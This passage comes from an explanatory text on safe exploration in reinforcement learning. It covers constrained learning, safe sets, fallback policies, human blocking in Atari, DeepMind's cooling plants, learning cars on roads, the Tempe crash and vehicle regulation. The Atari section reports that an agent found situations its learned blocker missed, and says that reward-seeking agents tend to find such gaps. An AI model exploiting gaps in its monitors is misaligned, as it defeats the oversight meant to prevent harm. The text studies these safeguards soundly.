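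## Robots and cooling plants that explore within limits

Exploration is riskier for robots and cooling plants than for a news recommender, which loses a click when it makes a bad choice. A robot can break itself or whatever it hits, and a badly run cooling plant can damage servers. Developers still have reasons to let these machines explore after release, because simulators never match a particular machine exactly and the machine changes as pipes clog and sensors drift. Researchers have therefore developed several methods for them to explore safely.

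### A limit on average cost

Constrained learning gives the system two separate scores. The reward measures how well it does its task, and the cost measures harm, such as the number of collisions. The aim is to find the policy π that

maximises J_r(π) while keeping J_c(π) ≤ d.

Here J_r is the expected total reward in an episode, J_c is the expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. Somebody still has to choose d, but the developer no longer has to say how many minutes saved are worth one collision, which was the awkward part of choosing L in the two-action example.

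A common way to enforce the limit, which Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, also use, is to train the system on a single combined score:

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for each unit of cost. The algorithm raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit, but never below zero.

Suppose a warehouse robot can work fast, with an average reward of 10 and a cost of 40 per episode, or carefully, with a reward of 6 and a cost of 10. The limit on average cost is 25. Working fast gives the higher combined score (reward minus λ times cost) as long as λ is below 4/30, or about 0.133. If λ starts at zero, rises by 0.001 for each unit of cost above the limit, and falls by the same amount for each unit below it, then each fast training round raises λ by 0.015. The robot works fast for nine rounds, over the limit every time,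 until λ reaches 0.135. It then works carefully for one round, which lowers λ to 0.12, and alternates between fast and careful rounds from then on. Its average cost while alternating is exactly 25, as required, but it exceeds the limit in every fast round.

Real algorithms change a policy gradually instead of switching between two, but they also tend to break the limit early. They usually start from a random policy with no information about which actions are dangerous, so they learn this by taking those actions. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such algorithms guarantee safety only once training has converged.

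Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei published in 2019, gave researchers a common way to measure this. In one task, a simple robot has to reach a series of goals on a floor scattered with vases and danger zones. It is penalized for hitting a vase, setting one moving too fast, or entering a danger zone. Researchers still use the tasks, including Mani and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues. Mani and colleagues argue that the right measure of safe exploration is the total penalty from all the policies tried in training, because a system may do a lot of damage before it learns a good policy.

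A limit on the average safety penalty can also allow rare disasters. A policy that incurs no penalty in 99 episodes out of 100 and a penalty of 2,000 in the other averages 20, which is within a limit of 25. Mani and colleagues tried to make such policies less likely during training. Before each update, their algorithm finds a slightly altered version of the policy that performs worse, and calculates the update from that version. This gives rare unsafe actions more weight. In simulated tasks it reduced the total number of failures and the number of episodes with very high penalties, but it doesn't guarantee that training will stay within the limit.

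### Growing a safe set

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses SafeOpt, an algorithm from the same year, to tune the controller settings of a small four-rotor drone. The engineers supply one group of settings they know to be safe and a minimum level of performance. The algorithm works outwards from those settings, trying only ones whose performance is predicted to stay above the minimum even on a pessimistic estimate.

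Suppose a machine has a single dial that runs from 1 to 10, and its performance score must never fall below 3. The engineers know that setting 2 scores 5, and they assume that the score changes by at most 1 for each unit on the dial. In the worst case, setting 4 therefore scores 5 − 2 = 3, which is just acceptable, while setting 5 might score only 2. The algorithm tries the furthest setting whose worst-case score is acceptable, then uses the result to work out whether it can safely go further.

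| Setting tried | Score | Settings it can now count as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (known at the start) | 5 | 1 to 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 to 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 to 8 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 1 to 8.2 |

After three tries, it has mapped most of the dial without going below 3. The same assumption also narrows the search for the best setting, because only settings between 3 and 5 could score more than 6, and none could score more than 6.5.

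Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt replaces the fixed slope with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose margin of error is narrow near settings already tried and wider further away. It then tries the setting with the widest margin of error among the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set.

The method's safety depends on the assumption about slope. If the score could actually change by 2 per unit, setting 4 might have scored 1, and the first try could have caused an accident. The method can also miss good settings. If the dial went up to 15, setting 13 might be excellent, but the algorithm would never reach it because it can't show that the settings in between are safe.

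SafeOpt also treats each try as separate, assuming that a decision doesn't change the state of the system. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) credits its simple algorithm and strong guarantees to this restriction. The assumption is reasonable for test flights that all start from the same place, but less so for a walking robot, since a step that is safe in the middle of a room may be dangerous at the top of the stairs.

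*Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) extends the idea of starting from a known safe action to systems that change over time, using data-centre cooling as an example. Its method allows an exploratory action only if the air would stay below its maximum temperature under every model in a range that very probably includes the true one. That probability has to be especially high when a system makes many decisions. A plant that changes its settings every five minutes makes 288 choices a day. If each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking a limit, the plant would break one on about a quarter of days.

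### Handing over to a fallback policy

A robot that moves through the world needs a way to tell whether it can still get out of trouble. One answer is to give it a fallback policy that takes over when the learning policy nears the limit. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, describe an algorithm of this kind called SOOPER. Before every action, it checks whether

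cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking this action and then handing over < d.

The learning policy acts if the estimated total cost for the episode is within the limit. Otherwise the fallback policy acts. For example, suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 4. The system predicts that taking the proposed action and then following the fallback policy for the rest of the episode would add 3. It adds another 2 because its models' predictions differ. The total is 9, so the learning policy acts. In a less familiar place, the predictions might differ more and the system might add 4 instead of 2. The total would then be 11, and the fallback policy would take over. The robot can therefore enter places that the fallback policy would avoid, as long as the fallback policy could still get it out without exceeding the limit.

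Between episodes, the system practises in a simulator that it has learned from its own data. It can take unsafe actions there, and it gets a bonus for going where its models disagree. A practice episode ends wherever the fallback policy would have taken over, and the learning policy then receives only a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback policy would have earned. This encourages it to find routes that don't trigger the fallback. When the researchers removed this rule in two simulated tasks, the penalties for unsafe behaviour stayed high.

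A filter intervenes more gently, replacing a dangerous action with the nearest safe one and then letting the learning system carry on. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes one for data-centre cooling. If the learning system proposes a setting that would overheat the hall, the filter searches for the smallest change that would keep the temperature safe. It predicts overheating using a model of heat flow fitted to records of normal operation. Because those records contain no overheating, the designers built physics into the model to help it extrapolate to those conditions.

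### Two experiments with a race car

In January 2026, Wendl and colleagues reported a test of SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. They measured the severity of a collision by the car's kinetic energy, so a crash at speed counted as much worse than a light touch.

The fallback policy came from a simulator, and the simulated car behaved differently from the real one. Delays in the controls and the motion-tracking cameras made the difference larger. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice the reward of the fallback policy, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. The researchers repeated the experiment with a fallback policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the limit.

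In May, Vignola and colleagues reported a test on the same kind of car with a different safeguard. Their algorithm keeps several models of how the car might respond and accepts a new policy only if every model predicts it will meet the safety limit. It also requires each policy to visit enough situations where the models' predictions differ, until no safe policy can meet that requirement. If the policy that looks best already meets it, the algorithm adds no exploration.

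The researchers first collected 25,000 steps of real driving with a safe but mediocre policy, then let the car learn for 75 episodes, and did this three times. The car improved on the starting policy and stayed within the limit. A version that used only the models' average prediction had higher costs during training. This suggests that being cautious where the models disagree reduces those costs, although three repetitions are few.

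In both experiments, "safe" means keeping expected cost within a limit, and Vignola and colleagues set the limit high enough to allow light contact with the tyres. Neither experiment shows that a car can learn without ever touching anything. Both also need a reset after each episode, which is easy with a toy car in a small arena.

Both papers prove that their algorithms stay within the limit with high probability, but the proofs rest on strong assumptions. Wendl and colleagues assume that the car's true behaviour lies within their models' margins of error, and that engineers know how sharply the car's motion can change. They also assume that, from any state, the fallback policy would use up no more of the limit than the best policy that stays within it. A fallback policy that could brake on dry ground but not on ice would not meet this last assumption.

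The proof by Vignola and colleagues needs at least one of the models to be close to the truth. If a randomly drawn model is close enough with probability q, the chance that all M models miss is (1 − q)^M. To keep this below 5%, M must be at least

log 0.05 / log(1 − q).

In their formula, q shrinks exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the car's state, which is seven here. With the other terms set to plausible round values, q is about 0.00003, and the proof requires about 109,000 models. The real car used five. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover this neural-network version. The evidence for its safety is therefore limited to three runs, and anyone using a different machine would have to test it again.

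### A person who blocks dangerous actions

People can often recognise danger without being able to write a rule for it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a person could keep a learning agent safe by watching it and blocking dangerous actions. The researchers used Atari games and defined certain events as catastrophes, such as the agent moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong.

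For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained a second network, the blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set it to block in uncertain cases, since a needless block does little harm. The blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

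Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games. Supervised agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker even prevented catastrophes by an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing them.

Road Runner was harder because the catastrophe, losing a life on the first level, can happen in many ways. Supervision cut the death rate from 1 in 200 frames to 1 in 10,000, but the agent found situations in which the blocker failed to recognise the danger. An agent seeking reward will tend to find such gaps, as the adversary did with KataGo's weakness against rings of stones.

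The researchers also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe always left the agent worse off. Even so, the agents never completely stopped causing them. This happened in Pong because an agent that had learned to avoid the forbidden zone had no fresh experience of the penalty, and further training gradually made it forget what it had learned. When the researchers froze the supervised agent's weights and made it always take its preferred action, it never tried to enter the zone. While it was still learning, it tried about once in 13 episodes, even when it always took its preferred action. A developer who relies on penalties alone should therefore expect old accidents to recur occasionally while the system keeps learning.

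Human supervision works only when the system is slow enough for a person to stop and a last-second correction can help. Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that such a correction could prevent. The larger obstacle is human labour, which they concluded would take years for other Atari games. Rare dangers add to that time because the blocker needs examples to learn from. If it needs 1,000, a person can collect them in 17 hours when the agent gets into danger once a minute, but needs almost three years when it does so once a day.

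### A cooling plant that explored in use

Some of these safeguards have worked together in real buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and Google, with the building-systems company Trane, let a learning agent run two cooling plants. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

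In such a plant, chillers cool the water that circulates through the building, and cooling towers release the heat outside. Fixed rules normally determine how many machines run and what temperatures and flows they aim for. The agent chose those targets to reduce the plant's energy use. Every five minutes it went through these steps.

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 rules about permissible actions. At one site it could set the chilled water to between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C), for example, and run one to three cooling towers.
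2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, as well as 24 quantities that had to stay within limits, such as water temperatures.
3. It threw out every combination that might break a limit. If water had to stay below 45 °F, a prediction of 44.2 °F passed when the networks typically differed by 0.5 °F, but not when they differed by 1 °F.
4. It chose one of the remaining combinations and sent it to the building's own control system, which ran further safety checks and could change it.

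In 95% of decisions, the agent chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In the other 5%, or about 14 times on each day it was in charge, it explored by drawing a combination at random, favoring those with low predicted energy use and high disagreement. Suppose the networks predict 500 kilowatts for one combination, give or take 5, and 510 for another, give or take 30. Normally, the agent compares 505 with 540 and takes the first. When exploring, it compares 495 with 480 and is more likely to take the second. Most of the combinations it considered were close to the current settings, so its exploratory changes were usually small.

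People could take over at any time. The old rules ran the plant by default, and the agent gained control only when an operator flipped a switch. Control went back to the rules automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or if it couldn't find a permissible action. Trane, DeepMind or Google could also switch the agent off if its choices made them uneasy, and an operator then had to switch it on again by hand.

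The agent and the old rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months. After adjusting for weather and demand, the researchers found that the agent used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex. They had improved the old rules beforehand, so the saving over a typical plant might be larger. The saving was smaller in hot weather, when the machines ran near full capacity and the agent had few options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly describes this evidence as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

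The agent sometimes broke the limits on temperatures and flows, about as often as the old rules did. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that its settings obeyed the 59 rules, because the agent checked those directly, but not that it would stay within the 24 other limits, because that depended on predictions about the weather and the building.

### Why the old records were not enough

The agent needed to explore because it couldn't learn to choose settings from the months of records that predated the experiments. The plants' old rules had always produced the same settings under the same conditions, so networks trained on those records could predict energy use quite well from the weather and demand without using the settings. This made them useless for choosing settings. Luo and colleagues eventually discarded the old records and trained only on data from the agent's own time in control, although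 they had about ten times as much of the older data.

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, measured the benefit of exploration on the server floor of a large data centre. For three hours, their system changed each fan speed and water valve by a small random amount every 30 seconds. It kept every setting within a range that past records showed to be safe, and it limited the size of each change to protect the hardware. The researchers then compared a controller that learned from this data with two others, running each for about a day.

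| Data the controller learned from | Amount | Cost of fan power and water |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes within the safe range | 3 hours | 110.2 |
| Ordinary running under the old controllers | 1 week | 117.9 |
| Settings that looked best at the time | 3 hours | 140.4 |

When temperature and pressure were close to their targets, the controller that learned from three hours of exploration cost less to run than the one that learned from a week of ordinary records, and the greedy controller cost the most. The greedy controller's disadvantage is probably overstated, because it had warmer water to work with. Over all times, the first two controllers cost about the same, but the one that learned from ordinary records kept less closely to its targets.

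Google had also given a learning system direct control of cooling in several of its data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system's improvement over past performance grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months, even though Google confined it to a narrow operating range. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence, and operators could override it at any time. Gamble and Gao do not say how much it explored, and the economics survey does not count it as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning.

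Live exploration may not always be necessary. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a system that learned from existing records and achieved savings of 14–21% in a working data centre. Savings at different sites aren't comparable, but this result suggests that some plants' records are varied enough to learn from.

Even then, a plant's records go out of date. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt builds up and regain it at once when someone cleans them. Sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. Luo and colleagues retrained their agent every day, partly for this reason. In one case a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the supply to exactly 45 °F and saved energy. This was correct if the supply sensor was accurate, but if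 that sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been too warm even though the sensor's reading was within the limit.

### Does safe exploration need the knowledge it is meant to gain?

To explore safely, a system must already know something about which actions are dangerous. Vignola and colleagues write that without any prior knowledge, the problem of safe exploration is generally ill-posed, because nobody can certify any policy as safe. This requirement can seem circular, since a system explores because it doesn't know what its actions do, but the knowledge each method starts with is different from the knowledge it gains, and usually much smaller.

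| Method | Known beforehand | Learned by exploring | What happens if the prior knowledge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained learning | What counts as harm, and how much is acceptable | Which actions cause harm | The system does damage that nobody counted |
| Safe set | One safe setting, and how sharply performance can change | How far the safe settings extend, and which is best | The system tries a dangerous setting |
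| Fallback policy | A cautious policy, and models with honest margins of error | A better policy | The fallback policy takes over too late |
| Filter | A model that predicts danger | A better policy within the model's limits | Dangerous actions get through |
| Human blocking | A person who can recognise danger in time | How to do the task well | The person, or the network that imitates them, misses a danger |

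Constrained learning doesn't need to know in advance which actions are dangerous, but it finds out by having accidents. The other methods need some knowledge of danger before they start, though knowing one safe way to do something is much easier than knowing the best way. In the dial example, one safe setting and a limit on the slope were enough to establish that every setting from 1 to 8.2 was safe. The race car started with a policy that could reach the goal cautiously and learned to earn twice the reward.

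The starting policy affects how quickly a robot learns as well as how safe it is. In a simulated task, Wendl and colleagues replaced their fallback policy with a hand-written rule that only braked. The robot stayed within the limit but learned more slowly, because a robot that has stopped gathers little useful experience.

The sceptic's stronger objection is that the prior knowledge is hard to check. A limit on the slope is a claim about settings that nobody has tried, and testing it directly would mean taking the risk it is supposed to prevent. Engineers have to support it with physics, experience of similar machines, or generous margins.

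The cooling plants show how incomplete such knowledge can be. Building managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance, and their first lists contained mistakes. Some limits contradicted each other and left the agent with no allowed action. Others ruled out settings that the old rules used routinely. The researchers noticed these mistakes because the faulty limits stopped the agent from doing something useful. A missing limit is harder to notice, since nothing goes wrong until the agent crosses it. Managers could correct their list while the plant was running because a mistake usually meant water that was a little too warm. If crossing a missing limit could kill someone, managers would have to find it before the agent's first try.

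## Letting a real car learn on the road

At least two research teams have let an untrained network learn to drive a full-sized car by trial and error on a real road. Learning took minutes in one case and a few hours in the other, and neither team reports a collision. Both relied on a safety driver, a person at the controls who takes over when the car goes wrong, and on conditions that ordinary traffic doesn't offer.

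### Fifteen minutes on a private road

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car weighing 500 kg, to follow its lane along 250 metres of private road. The network used images from a single camera, along with the car's speed and steering angle, to choose a new steering angle and a target speed.

An episode ended when the car exceeded 10 km/h or the safety driver intervened by steering, braking or pressing an emergency stop. The driver then moved the car back to the middle of the lane, which took about ten seconds, while the on-board computer spent about 25 seconds adjusting the network.

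The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the driver took over, so the rewards added up to the distance the car had covered by then. The researchers didn't have to define good driving or give the car a map, because the driver's interventions signaled when the car was driving badly. Each step counted for 10% less than the one before, so an intervention 30 steps away had about 4% of the weight of an immediate one.

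To explore, the car added noise to the actions it preferred. The noise x changed from one step to the next by the rule

x_next = x + θ(μ − x) + σε,

where ε is a fresh random number, σ sets the size of the new noise, and θ sets how strongly the total returns to its usual value, μ. In a simulator, the best settings were 0.6 for θ and 0.4 for σ. If μ is zero, 40% of the noise then carries over to the next step, so a swerve to the left lasts a little longer than it would if each step were independent. The researchers adjusted the noise for the real car, partly for the driver's sake. Larger noise exposes the network to more situations, but small noise that fades quickly is easier for a person to anticipate.

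| Policy | Training episodes | Distance driven in training | Training time | Interventions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | none | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 |

In the last row, a second network learned to reduce each image to a short list of numbers, starting with five episodes of purely random driving. The table gives the best result for each method, so a typical run may have gone worse. Even so, the car that learned fastest drove less than the length of the road in all its training, averaging 18 metres per episode. Driving that total distance at 10 km/h takes about 70 seconds, and most of the 15 minutes was spent on computing and putting the car back.

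The network's weights were random when real training began, but the researchers had already used simulated country roads to choose the learning rate and other settings. The simulated tests understated the benefit of compressing the images. Compression made little difference in simulation, but it cut the number of episodes by two-thirds on the real road, where scenes are more complicated.

These mistakes were acceptable mainly because the car was slow. At 10 km/h the Twizy had about one twenty-third of the kinetic energy it would have at 30 mph, and it moved less than three metres in the second a driver might need to react. The people most exposed were in the car and had chosen to be there. Other drivers sometimes wanted to use the road, so the researchers built an "undo" command that discarded an interrupted episode and restored the network to its earlier state.

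### A human teacher on a university campus

Seven years later, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Tianjin University tried something harder. In *From Learning to Mastery*, they trained a car on campus roads used by pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. The car had to pass a series of checkpoints and avoid anything in its way.

This car received no reward. Whenever the safety driver took over, the system stored both the action the car had proposed and the action the driver took instead. It then trained a network to value the driver's action at +1 and the car's at −1. When the driver didn't intervene, which was most of the time, the system valued the action by what it led to. If each step back in time shrinks a value by 10%, then, ignoring a small bonus for varied behaviour, an action that leads straight to an overridden one is worth −0.9, and the action before that −0.81. The car therefore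 learns to turn away before the driver has to act. But the system can't learn from these interventions about a danger the driver doesn't notice, just as a summariser's reward model can't learn from ratings about a fault the raters miss.

The car made 100,000 decisions at ten a second, which took about two and three-quarter hours, though the researchers round this to two. For the first 17 minutes it drove almost at random, and the driver took over often. The driver then took over less, and after a little over an hour the car could drive straight, though its speed still fluctuated. At around 50,000 decisions, the researchers introduced harder scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. The takeover rate jumped, but was falling again by 60,000. By 80,000, the car could complete the training route, Route 1, without help.

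The researchers then tested the car on its training route and on Route 2, where it had not trained. On Route 2 it steered round an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction. They report these individual successes but give no failure rate for either route.

They compared their method with others in a simulator, where each collision adds one to the safety cost. A person could take over in the first four methods in the table, while the last two learned without human help.

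| Method | Training steps | Total safety cost | Cost per 1,000 steps | Test runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's method (H-DSAC) | 50,000 | 32 | 0.64 | 83% |
| PVP, which it builds on | 50,000 | 34 | 0.67 | 80% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 49 | 0.98 | 70% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 56 | 1.12 | 30% |
| DSAC | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 7.4 | 77% |
| PPO | 1,000,000 | 45,120 | 45.1 | 44% |

The new method's total is about 230 times lower than that of DSAC, the better of the two methods that learned alone. Much of that gap comes from DSAC training for 20 times as many steps. Per step, the gap is about twelvefold, and a person was driving for 30% of the new method's steps. The new method's lead over PVP is smaller than the variation between runs. In tests, the trained policy still had 0.31 collisions per run, about one every three runs, which would be alarming on a campus.

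The real experiment was tolerable because a driver could override the car at any moment and the sequence apparently kept the most erratic driving away from the busiest scenes. The car also started with more help than the Twizy. Existing software detected obstacles and turned them into 240 distance measurements, so the network didn't have to learn from scratch what a pedestrian looks like. The case for this experiment is still weaker than the one for the private road, because the paper doesn't give the car's speed or mention telling passers-by that the car was learning.

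### Twelve random actions a mile

Now put an exploring car in ordinary traffic. Suppose it makes ten decisions a second and takes a random action 1% of the time, a tenth of the final rate in the Atari experiments. At 30 mph a mile takes 120 seconds, so the car makes 1,200 decisions and 12 of them are random. If one random action in a million were fatal (an assumption for illustration), the number of deaths per 100 million miles would be

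12 × 100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,200.

The US road-safety regulator estimated that the country had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2024. The exploring car would be 1,000 times as dangerous, even if it drove perfectly the rest of the time.

One in a million may be too pessimistic for a single decision, because a random turn of the wheel lasts a tenth of a second and the next decision can correct it. But a car that makes only such brief changes learns little about, say, a different way of joining a motorway. To learn that, it has to keep up the unfamiliar behaviour for a second or more, which is more dangerous. If each experiment lasted ten decisions, there would be 1.2 experiments per mile, and a one-in-100,000 chance of a death per experiment would again produce 1,200 deaths.

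Exploring less doesn't make the method workable. To add no more than 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which would double the present rate, the car would have to cut epsilon to 0.001%, or one random action every 83 miles. It could stay within the same limit with epsilon at 1% if no more than one random action in a billion were fatal. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about three billion random actions without a death, or 250 million miles of driving.

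A serious argument for exploring on the road is that it could save more lives than it takes. At the assumed rate, a million miles of exploration would kill 12 people. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so a discovery that made every car 10% safer would save nearly 4,000 lives annually. By the reasoning of the two-action example, the discovery would make up for those 12 deaths in about a day. This argument would be hard to answer if developers had no other way to make the discovery, but they can learn much of what they need in simulators and from ordinary driving. Nor can anyone promise in advance that random actions will yield a 10% improvement. The calculation also ignores whether the 12 people agreed to take part.

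### The death in Tempe

A safety driver is supposed to keep a car's bad action from killing someone. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car with one safety driver on board killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car was running software that Uber wanted to test, and it wasn't exploring or learning at the time.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict her path properly. The software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

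With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second, to avoid violent braking after false alarms, so the warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's maker, had built in. The company was relying on the driver, who had been watching a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

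The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its drivers. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and managers seldom checked the recordings that would have shown drivers using their phones. The investigators listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing among the other contributing factors.

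Uber did not adequately guard against what the NTSB calls automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The learning experiments largely avoided this problem because their cars drove too badly for drivers to stop paying attention. The Twizy's episodes, for example, ended every 18 metres. Supervision becomes much harder as a car improves and needs help only once in, say, 1,000 miles. Kendall and colleagues point out that rare interventions also give the network less to learn from.

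Even an attentive driver may be too late to correct a random action that the car takes in order to learn. A driver can often see an ordinary hazard developing, but a random swerve gives no warning. At 30 mph a car covers over 13 metres in one second, and when it passes a cyclist the gap may be only a metre.

### Bystanders and permanent harm

The people in the Twizy had agreed to the experiment, but a developer can't get consent from every pedestrian and driver who might encounter an exploring car on the road. Meyer's defence of experiments without consent doesn't cover these people, because the risk isn't low and anyone the car kills can't benefit from a later, safer version.

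A defender of on-road learning could reply that society lets teenagers learn on public roads without asking pedestrians either. The comparison is partly fair, since learners do make dangerous mistakes. But they don't turn the wheel at random to see what happens. They already have years of experience with roads and how people move, and they want to stay alive.

The "undo" command in the 2018 experiment could restore the network's weights, but it could not have reversed an injury. Someone hit by a car may die, and the harm to them is no smaller because the network learned from it.

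### Vehicle rules on learning in use

In June 2026 the UN forum that sets vehicle standards approved two parallel texts on self-driving cars, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. The two differ in legal force, although news reports often describe both as adopted.

Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, which are expected to include the members of the European Union, Japan and South Korea, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It isn't in force yet. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the new rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but in a treaty notice of 30 July the United Nations (2026) still called No. 185 a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, a period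 that ends at the end of January 2027.

GTR No. 26 is already on the UN's register. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for it on 24 June and three abstained. The regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, says that a party to the agreement should begin that process or explain in writing why it cannot adopt the text. In May 2026 the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force.

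Both texts require manufacturers to submit a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful person, and to keep monitoring their cars after release. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) uses the heading "Prohibition on self-modifying AI", but the sentence under it says only that the framework assumes a car's software will not change its driving behaviour by learning in the vehicle. This assumption is weaker than a ban, but a manufacturer would still have trouble departing from it, because an authority could learn little about a changed policy from evidence about the one it assessed.

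China's GB 44721:2026 is a mandatory national standard for cars, buses and lorries that drive themselves, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it takes effect on 1 July 2027 for new types of vehicle and 1 July 2028 for all types. When the system can't continue safely, or a person fails to respond to a request to take over, the vehicle must carry out a "minimum risk maneuver". It turns on its hazard lights and tries to stop at the roadside, or in its lane if a severe failure makes that unsafe. This legally required fallback policy limits the harm from a failure, but doesn't by itself permit the car to experiment.

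In regulated safety systems, learning "does not occur as incremental training in the field", according to a document on AI in vehicle safety that GlobalAutoRegs also summarises. Retraining produces a new version, which must be validated and assessed again before a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156, the existing rule on vehicle software. The statement about field learning describes industry practice, and the document doesn't itself create a duty. A UN working group on AI is still drafting its reference document, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that formal submission is planned for June 2027.

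Carmakers had accepted the principle well before the new texts. At a UN meeting in 2022, their international association agreed that a new version of AI software needs approval if it affects a function that regulators approve (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) says that developers test software and freeze it before putting it in cars. When carmakers and parts suppliers presented the paper, another delegate praised this practice.

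A frozen model can still explore, however. A manufacturer could release a policy with fixed weights and a built-in 1% chance of a random action, and no learning would take place in the vehicle. The comparison with a competent and careful driver would rule that car out, because such a driver doesn't experiment on other people. The same rules allow a company to learn without exploration by recording ordinary driving, retraining the policy off the road and submitting the result as a new version.

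## Robotaxi fleets: exploring in simulation and watching the road

Letting a robotaxi try random swerves among pedestrians would be irresponsible, but its policy still has to learn the consequences of a bad merge or a late turn. Driving companies therefore do their trial and error in simulators and put a policy on the road only after training. Because the cars don't explore on the road, the company needs other ways to detect changes in the streets or its own software. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the best example, and it publishes more about its driving than its competitors do.

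### Traffic that reacts

The simplest driving simulation replays a recording. The policy takes the place of the car that made the recording and can steer freely, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this open-loop simulation and compares it to stepping into a video. In closed-loop simulation, the other road users respond to what the car does.

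Suppose the policy pulls out at 10 metres per second (22 mph), 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. In real traffic, the driver behind would brake. Even gentle braking, at 1 metre per second squared, would bring that car down to the policy's speed after five seconds, with 7.5 metres to spare. In a replay, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the policy's car after four seconds. A policy trained on such results would learn never to join busy traffic.

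Replay can also make a dangerous action look safe. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the original car through, that driver slows down in every replay, even when the policy pulls out late or much too fast.

A driving policy can learn to avoid a wall from a replay of recorded driving, because the wall stays where it is whatever the car does. In replayed traffic, other road users react to the original driver rather than to the policy. To learn from its mistakes in traffic, the policy needs road users who respond to those mistakes and to its attempts to recover.

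### Apple's Gigaflow

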